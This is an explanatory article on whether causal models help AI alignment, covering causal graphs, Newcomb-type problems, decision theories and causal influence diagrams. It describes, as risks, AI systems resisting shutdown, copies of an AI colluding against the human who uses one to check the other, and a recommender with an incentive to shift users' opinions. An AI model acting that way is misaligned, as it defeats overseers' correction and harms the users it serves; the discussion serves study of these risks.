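# Are Causal Models Relevant to AI Alignment? The Case For and Against

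## What are causal models, and what is in dispute about their use for AI alignment?

A causal model describes mathematically which things in a system cause which others. Epidemiologists use causal models to estimate a drug's effects when nobody has run a trial, and economists use them to estimate the effects of a policy. Unlike a table of correlations, a causal model can show what would happen if someone took an action, and what would have happened if they had acted differently.

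AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want them to do. Much of the research on it responds to the long-term risk that advanced systems will cause catastrophic harm once people can no longer correct them. Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), traces this risk to the difficulty of writing down goals. Designers give a system an objective that only approximates what they want. The system becomes very good at pursuing that objective, which in the worst case gives it a reason to ignore an instruction to shut down, or to stop anyone from giving one. Experts disagree about how realistic this is, and Carey thinks agreement will be hard to reach because the case for the risk depends on speculation about systems that nobody has built yet.

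Some alignment researchers think causal models are a foundation for solving this problem. Others think they are irrelevant to it, or that they help only with more ordinary failings of machine learning.

### Graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. An arrow from A to B means that changing A, with the other variables held fixed, can change B. Whoever draws the graph chooses the variables. Each variable needs agreed ways to measure and set it, because otherwise "changing A" has no definite meaning. A structural causal model adds a function for each variable that determines its value from its direct causes and a random input. The random inputs represent everything the graph leaves out.

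Consider a drug and three variables: severity of illness (S), whether the patient gets the drug (D), and recovery (R). Doctors prefer to give the drug to the sickest patients, so there is an arrow from S to D. Severity and the drug both affect recovery, so there are arrows from S to R and from D to R. Half the patients are mild cases, of whom 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. The other half are severe cases, of whom 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it. Doctors give the drug to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones. For a thousand patients, that comes to:

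| | Got the drug | Recovered | Went without | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The drug helps both mild and severe cases, yet patients who took it recovered less often than patients who did not. Four fifths of the patients who took the drug were severe cases, compared with one fifth of those who did not. Severity distorts the comparison because it is a confounder, a common cause of taking the drug and of failing to recover.

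The graph makes the correction mechanical. It implies that the probability of any combination of values is a product with one term per variable, each term depending only on that variable's direct causes:

$$P(s, d, r) = P(s)\,P(d \mid s)\,P(r \mid s, d)$$

An intervention, written do(D = d), sets the drug variable from outside and so cuts the arrow into it. Perhaps a health authority gives the drug to everybody. The doctors' habits, which the middle term describes, then no longer matter, and that term drops out:

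$$P(s, r \mid do(D = d)) = P(s)\,P(r \mid s, d)$$

This is the truncated factorisation. For a graph of any size, with variables V₁ to Vₙ and an intervention on one of them, X, the rule is to multiply the terms for all the others and leave out the term for X:

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n \mid do(X = x)) = \prod_{V_i \neq X} P(v_i \mid \text{direct causes of } V_i)$$

The formula holds for combinations of values in which X equals x. All other combinations get probability zero.

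The overall recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% if everybody gets the drug, and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60% if nobody does. So the drug raises recovery by ten points, although in the raw figures the rate is fourteen points lower among patients who took it. The two calculations differ only in how they weight mild and severe cases. The raw comparison uses each group's share among patients who got the drug, while the intervention uses its share among all patients.

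The table alone doesn't establish any of this. Suppose instead that the clinic records severity a week after the first dose, and that the drug makes mild cases severe. The arrow now runs from D to S, and nothing confounds the drug with recovery. The raw estimates, 58% and 72%, are then correct, and a doctor should stop prescribing the drug. The same thousand records can support opposite advice, and choosing between them requires knowing how the illness works.

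Identifying a causal quantity means showing that it can be computed from the available data and stated assumptions. In the original story, researchers can identify the drug's effect because the clinic recorded severity. If it had not, they could not have computed the 70% and 60% from the records.

### Counterfactuals

An intervention concerns what would happen to patients in general, while a counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened. For example, if a mildly ill patient took the drug and recovered, a counterfactual question is whether she would have recovered without it.

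We can use a structural causal model to work out what would have happened without a drug in three steps. First, we infer the background conditions by using what actually happened to update the probabilities of the random inputs. Second, we intervene by setting the drug variable to "no" and cutting the arrow into it. Third, we predict the outcome by running the functions forward with the updated inputs.

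Carrying this out requires the functions, and the known recovery rates are not enough to determine them. Perhaps 80% of mild patients recover with or without the drug, 10% recover only with it, and 10% never recover. These shares match the known recovery rates of 90% with the drug and 80% without it. The patient took the drug and recovered, so she is not in the last group, and the probability that she would have recovered without it is 80/90, or 89%. But perhaps 70% recover either way, 20% recover only with the drug, and 10% recover only without it, because it harms them. These shares match the same rates, but the probability is now 70/90, or 78%.

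No trial, however large, can distinguish the two stories, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. The data narrow the answer to between 78% and 89%, but they don't show whether the drug harms one mild patient in ten or none. Carey calls such questions cross-world because they combine what happens under incompatible interventions, and reports the usual criticism that in most cases nobody can compute the answer without assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. Researchers can often still give bounds. The criticism matters for alignment because several of the proposed formal definitions, including those of harm and blame, are cross-world.

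Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed most of this framework, sorts questions into a hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual, where each level requires more knowledge than the one below. Data alone is enough to answer questions about associations. Questions about interventions also require the arrows showing which variables cause which, and counterfactual questions require the functions that determine each variable from its causes.

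Many statisticians work instead with potential outcomes. They assign each patient two outcomes from the start, one with the drug and one without, and treat the outcome that did not occur as missing data. The groups in the two stories above are the possible pairs of outcomes. Researchers, including Carey, commonly treat this approach, the Neyman–Rubin model, as equivalent to Pearl's structural equations. The choice between them matters little to the dispute about AI.

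### The dismissal

The bluntest statement against causal work in AI safety comes from a forum user, IlyaShpitser, in *All of IlyaShpitser's Comments + Replies*, the Alignment Forum's collection of his remarks. He appears to be Ilya Shpitser, a causal inference researcher whose work on fairness Carey cites, since the account bears his name and its owner mentions a conference paper as his own group's. The criticism therefore seems to come from someone who has used these tools himself.

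He wrote that he had once given a talk at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford, on how to solve Newcomb-type problems with causal graphs. (In these decision theory puzzles, someone has predicted the agent's choice and set the payoffs accordingly.) He added that the idea was not even original, and that he did not think "any of this stuff is interesting, or relevant for AI safety." He also mentioned a sizeable literature that applies causal ideas to robustness and fairness. He concluded that people who want to worry about the end of the world could worry about climate change, pandemics and the rise of fascism instead.

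That makes three separate claims in about as many lines, and they need different treatment.

IlyaShpitser's claim of irrelevance is ambiguous, because "this stuff" could mean causal graphs for Newcomb-type problems or causal methods for AI safety in general. Another user, Chris_Leong, asked him which he meant. An exchange elsewhere on the same page gives some evidence for the narrow reading. IlyaShpitser told Tom Everitt, a DeepMind researcher who works on causal approaches to safety, that the work under discussion was "pretty interesting" and linked to papers on policies that act along only some causal paths. Everitt replied that one of them looked quite relevant to a project of his own. IlyaShpitser probably would not have shared these papers if he thought the whole field was pointless. The broad reading is still the one worth testing, because others hold it whether or not he does.

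His remark about robustness and fairness is partly a concession. Robustness here means that a model keeps working when its data change, and fairness means that attributes such as race or sex do not improperly influence its decisions. Nobody in this dispute denies that causal ideas have been useful in both areas. But by contrasting that literature with AI safety, he suggests that its lessons do not apply there. Whether they do is an empirical and technical question. It matters because a system that fails when its surroundings change might be a nuisance or a catastrophe depending on what it controls, and the mathematics of the failure could be the same in both cases.

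The list of more pressing dangers doesn't address causal methods, so a person could accept or reject it whether they think causal graphs are the best tool for alignment or useless.

He gives no developed argument for any of this, and a passing forum comment doesn't need one. The case against has to come from statisticians who distrust untestable counterfactuals, alignment researchers who doubt that diagrams capture the incentives that matter, and people inside the programme, including Carey, who have written frankly about its limits.

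### The case for causal foundations

The organised case in favour comes mostly from the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members use causal models to study agents and their incentives, aiming to design safe and fair AI. The papers it lists date from 2019 to 2024 and cover incentives, deception, harm, fairness, games and decision theory. A conference tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) lists members from Google DeepMind, Oxford, Imperial College and several other universities. Everitt (2022) announced a talk arguing that Pearl's kind of causality offers a useful formal framework for reasoning about AI risk.

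In 2023 the group explained its reasoning to a wider audience in a series of posts, which Everitt, Hammond and colleagues introduced. They begin with agents, which they define as systems that act as if they were trying to steer the world in some direction. They argue that agents are unusually dangerous because influence over the world helps with many goals. A capable system with the wrong goal might therefore resist attempts to redirect it, unlike an asteroid heading for Earth. Managing that danger requires knowing what agents are, how they arise, how to recognise them and what they will do in new situations.

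Causality comes up in those questions because many of their concepts have causal content. According to Everitt and colleagues, a system is an agent if its goals cause its behaviour. An intention is a reason for acting, so it is a cause of the action. They add that harm, manipulation and deception concern how one party influenced another's well-being, actions or beliefs, and that fairness concerns how a decision responds to a personal attribute. Carey observes that when people call a system controllable, they presumably mean that the overseer's instructions have some causal effect on what the system does. In the tutorial, Carey and colleagues arranged these and other notions, including gratitude, as branches of a single tree with causality at the root.

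This is only a partial argument for *using causal models*. Poisoning is a causal concept too, and courts convicted poisoners for centuries without them. The group has to show that writing the concepts in formal causal language lets people settle questions they could not settle otherwise, such as whether two apparently different problems are the same, whether a proposed safeguard fails, or whether a certain design can give a system a certain motive. It has produced theorems that bear on these questions. Everitt and colleagues present their programme as a complement to interpretability, governance, evaluations of dangerous capabilities and other lines of work.

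The number of arguments has since grown, and by April 2025 people working on causal approaches to safety were giving at least twelve, which fall into five kinds.

- **What a system knows.** Theorists could ask whether an AI system could ever predict the outcome of experiments that nobody has run, given the data it has; this is a problem of identification. They could reconstruct the system's world model from its behaviour, and read its beliefs off that model. A recruitment system believes that age is irrelevant to success in a job, on this account, if its assessment of a candidate would have stayed the same had the candidate's age been different.
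- **What a system will do in unfamiliar conditions.** If new conditions come from changes in particular causal mechanisms, then knowing which mechanisms changed may yield a guarantee of worst-case performance, or rule out some of the actions an agent might take. It may also show when a proxy goal, one that matched the intended goal in training, will come apart from it.
- **What the words mean.** Causal language could supply exact definitions of harm, fairness and incentives, and a way to assess whether people are losing control over their own decisions as machines take more of them over.
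- **What goes on inside a system.** A good explanation of a decision picks out its causes. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, can check a proposed explanation by changing the part of the network it refers to and seeing whether the output changes to match.
- **How people check a system.** Overseers could estimate the effects of an AI system's proposed plan from independent data before they let it proceed, and evaluators could design experiments that isolate the effect they want to measure.

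These twelve claims vary greatly in strength. Hardly anyone would dispute that safety evaluations should be well-designed experiments, but randomised trials are older than causal graphs and do not need them. Guarantees that hold in unfamiliar conditions would be far more useful, but they require knowing beforehand which mechanisms may change and which will not. Inferring a system's beliefs from its world model assumes that it has such a model and that people can access it. Most of the twelve also describe what the tools could do if researchers developed them further.

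Researchers are still interested in using causal models for AI alignment. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) takes a causal perspective on training systems to follow people's preferences. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to enter the field, cites Pearl's textbook and a theorem that links robust agents to causal models of the world. This continued interest is weak evidence that causal models are useful.

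### What "relevant" can mean

The two sides often talk past each other because they expect different things of a relevant tool. At least four are worth keeping apart.

A causal model may help to *describe* a problem. Someone draws a diagram of an overseer's instruction, the system's action and the outcome, with arrows showing which affects which. If the diagram exposes an ambiguity, or shows that two known problems have the same structure, it is useful even if no engineer ever sees it. Most of the working group's general case for causal models rests on this use, which has a good record. Carey, looking back on his own thesis, judges that it succeeded in making safety questions more precise and organised.

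*Predicting* behaviour requires more, because the model must be right about a particular system. In the drug example, the arrow between severity and treatment could be drawn in either direction, but only one direction gave the correct forecast. The group's main tool, the causal influence diagram, is a causal graph in which some nodes represent an agent's decisions and others represent its utility. Researchers usually use it to work out what an agent would do if it chose the best available policy, which may differ from what a trained network does.

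The models may also help in *designing* a system, but only if some result changes what engineers build. For example, an engineer might alter a training objective so that a recommender system isn't rewarded for changing its users' tastes. Carey claims only partial success in applying his concepts to safe design. By mid-2024, few people had tried to turn those concepts into practical specifications, and he thought it was too early to say how well those attempts would go.

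*Assurance* is the hardest of the four. It means having good grounds for confidence that a system will stay safe in untested situations, which is what long-term risk calls for. The 70% recovery rate is correct if severity is the only confounder, but nobody could detect a second one from the records. Doctors can guard against that by randomising who gets the drug, but nobody can repeatedly deploy a system that might escape correction to find out whether it does. Choosing the variables is also difficult, because a very capable system may use concepts that don't match any node in its overseers' diagram. Defenders reply that ordinary language and every other formalism have the same weakness, and that people using causal graphs at least have to say which variables they mean. That is a fair defence of causal graphs as a language for describing the problem, but assurance also requires evidence that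 the variables in the diagram are the ones that matter in the system.

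## Do causal graphs solve Newcomb-type problems, and would that help alignment?

The best choice in Newcomb's problem can depend on which variable in a causal graph we take the agent to control. In the problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a woman faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already guessed what she will do, and he is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She knows the rules but not his guess.

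### Two calculations and one graph

One way to choose is to treat each act as evidence of whether the million is there. Of the people who take one box, 99% find the million, compared with 1% of those who take both.

$$E[\text{money} \mid \text{one box}] = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$E[\text{money} \mid \text{two boxes}] = 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by these conditional averages, so it recommends taking one box. It would do so for any predictor with accuracy above 50.05%.

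Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they bring about. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing she does now can change that. If q is the probability that it is there, then:

$$E[\text{money} \mid do(\text{one box})] = 1{,}000{,}000\,q$$

$$E[\text{money} \mid do(\text{two boxes})] = 1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000$$

Two boxes come out $1,000 ahead whatever the value of q.

The causal graph has arrows to the money (M) from the act (A) and from the prediction (P). No arrow runs from the act to the prediction, because the prediction came first, and none runs from the prediction to the act, because she doesn't know what he predicted. Something else must explain why the two match so often. The obvious candidate is a disposition (T) that the predictor can detect and that also leads her to act as she does. With arrows from T to A and from T to P, the probability of any combination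 of values is:

$$P(t, p, a, m) = P(t)\,P(p \mid t)\,P(a \mid t)\,P(m \mid a, p)$$

Intervening on the act removes the term P(a | t). The remaining terms give the prediction the same probabilities whichever act we set, so q stayed the same. The disposition is a confounder, like severity of illness in the drug example. Anyone who accepts the correction for the drug seems bound to accept it here too, and take both boxes.

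But we can also intervene on the disposition, which removes P(t) and leaves the other terms alone. Suppose that the disposition settles the act and that the predictor reads it correctly 99% of the time. Then:

$$E[\text{money} \mid do(T = \text{one-boxer})] = 990{,}000$$

$$E[\text{money} \mid do(T = \text{two-boxer})] = 11{,}000$$

These match the evidential figures because T has no causes in the graph. With no incoming arrows to cut, setting T has the same consequences as observing it. Yet every arrow is an ordinary causal one, and none points backwards in time.

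A two-boxer can accept both calculations. She would gladly have become a one-boxer before the predictor looked, but now she can only choose which boxes to take. The forum post *Why one-box?* describes a reply of this kind, which distinguishes the best decision theory to follow from the rational act. If she had a one-boxer's disposition and took both boxes anyway, she would expect $991,000. The one-boxer can answer that if the disposition settles the act, nobody who has it takes both boxes, so she could expect $991,000 only if someone else intervened to change her act.

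### Spohn's argument for one box

When IlyaShpitser dismissed his own talk on Newcomb-type problems, he mentioned that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had published something similar. Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) argues that people can take one box and still be causal decision theorists. Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976. Two-boxers usually explain why they end up with less money by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, but Spohn came to find this answer self-pitying and wrong.

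Ordinary decision graphs contain acts and events, but not the decision that causes the act. Spohn adds a node for the agent's whole state of mind, including her beliefs and desires, which results in an intention. He calls the enlarged graph reflexive because the agent is thinking about what causes her own behaviour.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, illustrates the idea. A scientist offers a volunteer $10,000 if, by midnight, he intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make him feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner checks his intention, and the reward doesn't depend on whether he drinks. He can foresee that by noon he will have no reason to drink, so it seems that he can't sincerely intend to. Spohn replies that this reasoning assumes he decides at noon. If he truly decides before midnight and refuses to reopen the question, his decision causes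 both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Ordinary causal reasoning then favours deciding to drink.

According to Spohn, Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Ellery Eells had earlier proposed a graph in which some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the person's decision. Two-boxing is the better choice on that graph, because once the person knows her own state of mind, her act carries no further information about the unknown factor, and so none about the prediction. Spohn instead makes the decision the common cause of the act and the prediction, so deciding on one box makes the million likely.

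If we redraw his graph without the decision node, an arrow appears from the act to the prediction. This "shadow arrow", as he calls it, stands for the missing common cause and doesn't mean that her act changes the past.

Spohn denies that this makes him an evidential decision theorist, because evidence from a common cause matters to him only when that cause is the agent's own decision. Suppose smoking is harmless, but one gene causes both the desire to smoke and lung cancer. Abstaining would not prevent cancer, so Spohn, like other causal decision theorists, sees no reason to abstain. Now suppose the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking. A rational person would then do best not to have the desire, and so would not smoke.

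Spohn's account therefore depends on when she decides. In the story, she may hear the rules only when she is in front of the boxes, after the predictor has acted. Spohn suggests that she was committed all along by being rational, and that deliberating only reveals this to her, just as people who have never thought about polar bears in Africa already have a settled view on whether there are any. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

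Relying on an early commitment is a serious weakness when the chooser is human, because it has to survive the moment when she sees that the second box is worth another $1,000. If she can still reconsider then, her final decision comes too late to influence the predictor. The graph shows what follows if she decided before the prediction, but not whether she did.

### Which variable each theory sets

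In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a different node. Spohn's decision is a physical state of mind at a particular time, whereas they treat a choice as a mathematical fact, the output of a function that the agent's mind computes. A predictor who simulates her computes the same function, much as two calculators on different continents both show 56 for 7 × 8 although neither affects the other. Functional decision theorists take one box because they intervene on the function's output wherever it is computed, including in the predictor's simulation, while causal decision theorists intervene only on the physical act.

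To compare such proposals, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give each variable in a graph a second node for the mechanism that generates it. The mechanism behind a decision D is a decision rule, written D̃, which specifies what the agent does on each observation she might make. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow from the decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction replaces the vague disposition. The theories then differ in a single line of notation, where U is utility and "obs" is whatever the agent has observed:

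- Evidential decision theory maximises E[U | D = d, obs].
- Causal decision theory maximises E[U | do(D = d), obs].
- Functional decision theory maximises E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)], in a graph whose arrows include logical dependence.

Two choices produce these formulas. The first is whether to condition on the decision, intervene on it physically, or intervene on it logically. The second is whether the agent picks an act based on what it has observed or picks the best rule while ignoring the observation. MacDermott and colleagues call the latter option updateless. Together, the choices give six theories, and two more problems help distinguish them.

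In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes. One holds $1,000, and the predictor has put $1 million in the other if and only if he expects her to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees the million. Evidential and causal decision theorists alike take both boxes, because they can already see what is inside. The predictor expects this, so they average only $11,000. An agent who had committed in advance to leaving the $1,000 whenever she saw the million would average $990,010.

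In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs with identical source code each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Functional, using observations | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
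| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional (updateless) | one box | one box | cooperate |

The updateless causal theory is the most instructive row because it needs only physical causes. It takes one box for the same reason that intervening on the disposition favoured one box. But it defects against a twin, because physically changing how one copy of the code compiles doesn't change the other copy. Only conditioning or a logical intervention can connect the two players' choices.

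### What the graph leaves open

Drawing Newcomb's problem as a causal graph lets two people who disagree about it find the exact symbol on which they differ. But the graph doesn't show which node the agent controls.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gets a definite ranking by asking which theory a policy-maker should instil in a whole population. Let Δ be the amount by which instilling causal rather than evidential decision theory raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. The causal theorists gain $1,000 each from the second box, but lose the million with extra probability Δ. They do better on average only if:

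$$\Delta < \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.001$$

The predictor's accuracy doesn't determine Δ. If he goes by age, sex and education, he might be highly accurate now, but teaching people a new theory wouldn't change any of those traits, so Δ is zero and causal decision theory wins by $1,000. If he watches eye movements or neural activity that reflect how people reason, Δ might be as high as 0.98, and evidential decision theory wins by $979,000. The usual story includes his success rate but not his method, and the causal model makes that omission clear. A committed two-boxer can still accept this, because choosing what to teach people before the prediction is a different decision from choosing what to take afterwards.

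Logical interventions raise a further difficulty. When we set a physical variable from outside, the arrows show what changes and what stays the same. But if a function in fact outputs "one box", asking what would follow if it output "two boxes" means supposing a false statement of mathematics, and there is no agreed rule for which other mathematical facts to hold fixed. For example, it is unclear whether 7 × 4 would still be 28 if 7 × 8 were 57. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, used Pearl's interventions to formalise causal decision theory and thought that graphs could plausibly capture logical dependence as well, although it was not yet obvious how.

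Eight years later, MacDermott and colleagues still described the difficulty as an "epistemic problem". To apply causal decision theory, a researcher could in principle assign acts at random to similar agents, as long as the predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. No comparable experiment exists for logical interventions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that the updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, since it requires only correlations and the two theories differ mainly on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined.

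Inexact copies of an agent make the problem harder. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which examines agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes Newcomb-like problems as cases where the world contains several pieces that roughly resemble the agent. One idea is that an agent has complete "logical control" over its exact copies, but it is much less clear how much control it has over a program that shares most, though not all, of its training.

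A more general worry is that we can only understand counterfactuals in terms of other counterfactuals. One participant in an online discussion defended this view, saying that all knowledge is circular but that counterfactuals are harder to avoid than most concepts. The tutorial by Carey and colleagues, for example, defines A as a cause of B if an outside intervention that changed A would also change B, and "would" already expresses a counterfactual.

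Another participant asked how this differed from justification simply stopping at some point, which they considered good in a mathematical system or physical theory as long as people clearly identify the stopping points. When the defender said that not all circular arguments are valid, someone objected that something must then separate the valid ones from the rest, and that this other factor might provide all the justification.

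This circularity does little harm in medicine, where researchers can take "giving the drug" as understood, run a trial and check the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, experiments would confirm both forecasts. Moving people's hands after the prediction would confirm that taking the second box adds $1,000, and changing their dispositions before the prediction would confirm that one-boxers get rich. Neither experiment shows which of these interventions a person is making when she deliberates.

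### Would an answer help alignment?

People rarely meet reliable predictors or exact copies of themselves. MacDermott and colleagues point out that AI systems might often meet both, because other agents can copy or inspect their code and weights. A trained network also fits Spohn's graph better than a person does. If its weights stay fixed after training, they exist before anyone predicts its output, and they influence both the prediction and the output.

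Newcomb-type problems bear most directly on safety through the risk that AI systems will collude. Several proposals for controlling advanced AI use one system to criticise another, in the hope that neither will let the other misbehave. In the tutorial's example, a helper agent assesses a learning agent on behalf of a human. The agents can "defect", meaning that the learner behaves well and the helper criticises it, or they can cooperate to manipulate the human. If they are copies, this resembles the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, except that the human wants them to defect. Agents that treat their choices as linked might cooperate against the person they are supposed to serve, so a decision theory that earns more money in Newcomb-type problems can also be more dangerous to build into an AI.

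Learning systems can also face Newcomb-like conditions without a highly accurate predictor. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies settings where rewards depend on an agent's policy as well as its action. A self-driving car might try careful and aggressive driving on random days and find that careful driving works better. Once such cars are common, other drivers learn that they are timid and start cutting them off. A policy of careful driving then has a drawback that a single careful manoeuvre does not.

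Their version of Newcomb's problem uses small payoffs. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box, and suppose that the predictor's guess follows the same probability. Taking one box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns:

$$p \times 10p + (1 - p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p$$

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But a learner that compares the two acts finds two-boxing better by 5 at every value of p, so it drifts towards p = 0 and earns 5. Bell and colleagues study agents that learn a value for each act and increasingly choose the highest-valued one. They prove that if such an agent explores enough, its value estimates become accurate, and it settles on a policy, then every act the policy uses must be the best available given that the agent follows that policy. They call such policies ratifiable. In some environments no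 ratifiable policy is optimal, and some agents never settle on a policy. Researchers still use Newcomb's problem to test learning algorithms, for instance in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

These results also support the sceptics. Designers don't usually install a decision theory in a trained system, and the way a system learns doesn't determine one by itself. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor guesses each act with fixed accuracy, rather than responding to the policy, the problem becomes an ordinary learning task. The same learner should then end up taking one box, because one-boxing pays more on average. Oesterheld (2019) considers agents that aim to maximise an overseer's scores. The agent uses one decision theory to choose acts that will score well, the overseer may use another to calculate the scores,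 and which theory describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation. Proving that one theory is rational would not show what a given training process produces.

### How language models choose

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which had nine language models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar its opponent was to itself, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers for each setting.

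Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models cooperated more as the similarity score rose, from never at 0% to always at 100%, and first reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 70% cooperation at a score of 80%, then dropped to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

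Another model searched the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. The players' concern for their own payoffs was important throughout, while concern for their total welfare was mostly absent. The argument that similar reasoners will make the same choice became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. Some models treated the score s as the probability that the opponent would match their move, and usually assumed that the opponent would otherwise defect. On these assumptions, if mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and cooperating alone gives 0, then cooperation has an expected payoff of 3s and defection has a payoff of 1. A model should therefore cooperate when s exceeds 1/3.

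That looks like evidential decision theory, but the models didn't follow it consistently. Three models cooperated even when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were only random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities, and cooperation became very difficult with more than two players. An overseer couldn't safely infer from these results whether two copies would collude over something that mattered.

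Models' stated views on decision theory also depend on their training. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to express more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory. But questions about attitudes can be poor measures. One question is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce an agent closer to causal than to evidential decision theory. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the causal answer, but someone who prefers evidential decision theory could also think no warning is necessary.

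Training can also move a model toward causal decision theory. The research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that, after reinforcement learning in games against a twin, the language model Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct, in a test with 1,000 samples. The direction of this change is consistent with the work of Bell and colleagues. When an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the policies they call ratifiable are those from which neither player would gain by deviating alone. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that means defection. However, their theorem covers learners that estimate the value of each act, and language models often learn by other methods. Training in a narrow game even changed the model's answers to abstract questions, but one model isn't enough to establish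 a pattern.

No safety method yet depends on which decision theory is right. For example, engineers who fear collusion can test pairs of copies directly or choose an overseer unlike the system it checks. Causal graphs help them state what they are testing, particularly whether a system responds to the effects of its action or to what its policy implies about other systems. This distinction also matters for incentive analysis, which MacDermott and colleagues say has so far assumed that agents follow causal decision theory. Such an analysis could miss some incentives of an agent that treats its choices as linked to those of its copies.

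## Can causal diagrams reveal and remove an AI system's harmful incentives?

Incentive analysis looks for routes from what a system can affect to what earns it reward. Engineers can often do this before training, because they decide what the system observes, what it can choose and how to calculate its reward. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, proposed using a graph to identify which variables an agent may have an incentive to observe and which it may have an incentive to control. These variables may need extra protection. Training methods can also have different graphs, so engineers could compare methods by the incentives they create.

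### Four incentives in one diagram

A causal influence diagram has nodes for an agent's decisions, nodes for its utility, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision means that the agent can observe that variable when it chooses. Every non-decision node can have a function, as in a structural causal model. The agent supplies the functions for its decisions, and these make up its policy. Once we fix a policy, we have an ordinary structural causal model and can calculate counterfactuals and the effects of interventions.

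Decision analysts originally used influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them to predict what a machine learning system will do if training finds the best policy for its objective. In one of their examples, a recommender system earns reward when a user clicks. Its designers want it to show posts that suit her interests, but they don't want it to polarise her so that her clicks become easier to predict. The variables are her original opinions (B), the system's model of those opinions (M), the posts it shows (D), her opinions after reading them (O) and her clicks (U). The arrows are:

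$$B \to M \to D, \qquad B \to O, \qquad D \to O, \qquad D \to U, \qquad O \to U$$

Everitt and colleagues define four properties that a variable X can have in such a diagram, and prove a graphical test for each.

| Property of X | Meaning | Test on the graph | In the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could do better if it observed X before choosing | With an arrow added from X to the decision, X can still carry information about utility that the agent's other observations lack | B, M |
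| Response incentive | Every optimal policy changes its decision in some cases when X changes | A directed path runs from X to the decision, after deleting arrows from useless observations | B, M |
| Value of control | The agent could do better if it could set X itself | A directed path runs from X to utility, after the same deletions | B, M, O, U |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent can change its utility by influencing X | A directed path runs from the decision through X to utility | O, U |

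The test for value of information uses a rule called d-separation, which shows whether two variables can be informative about each other once we know some others. We follow every path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A known variable blocks a path if it is a link in a chain or a common cause. A common effect blocks a path unless we know it, or know something that it affects. If U^D is the utility downstream of the decision and Pa^D is everything the agent observes, then an observation X is useless whenever the rest of these variables block every path:

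$$X \perp U^D \mid (Pa^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

Designers may want a system to have a response incentive. The recommender should respond to the user's interests, and a robot should respond to its shutdown button. Value of control is too broad to identify a threat, because the recommender would gain from choosing the user's original opinions but has no way to change them. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if influencing that variable is useful to the agent and the agent can do it. The recommender has this incentive over the user's later opinions, O, which is the problem the designers feared.

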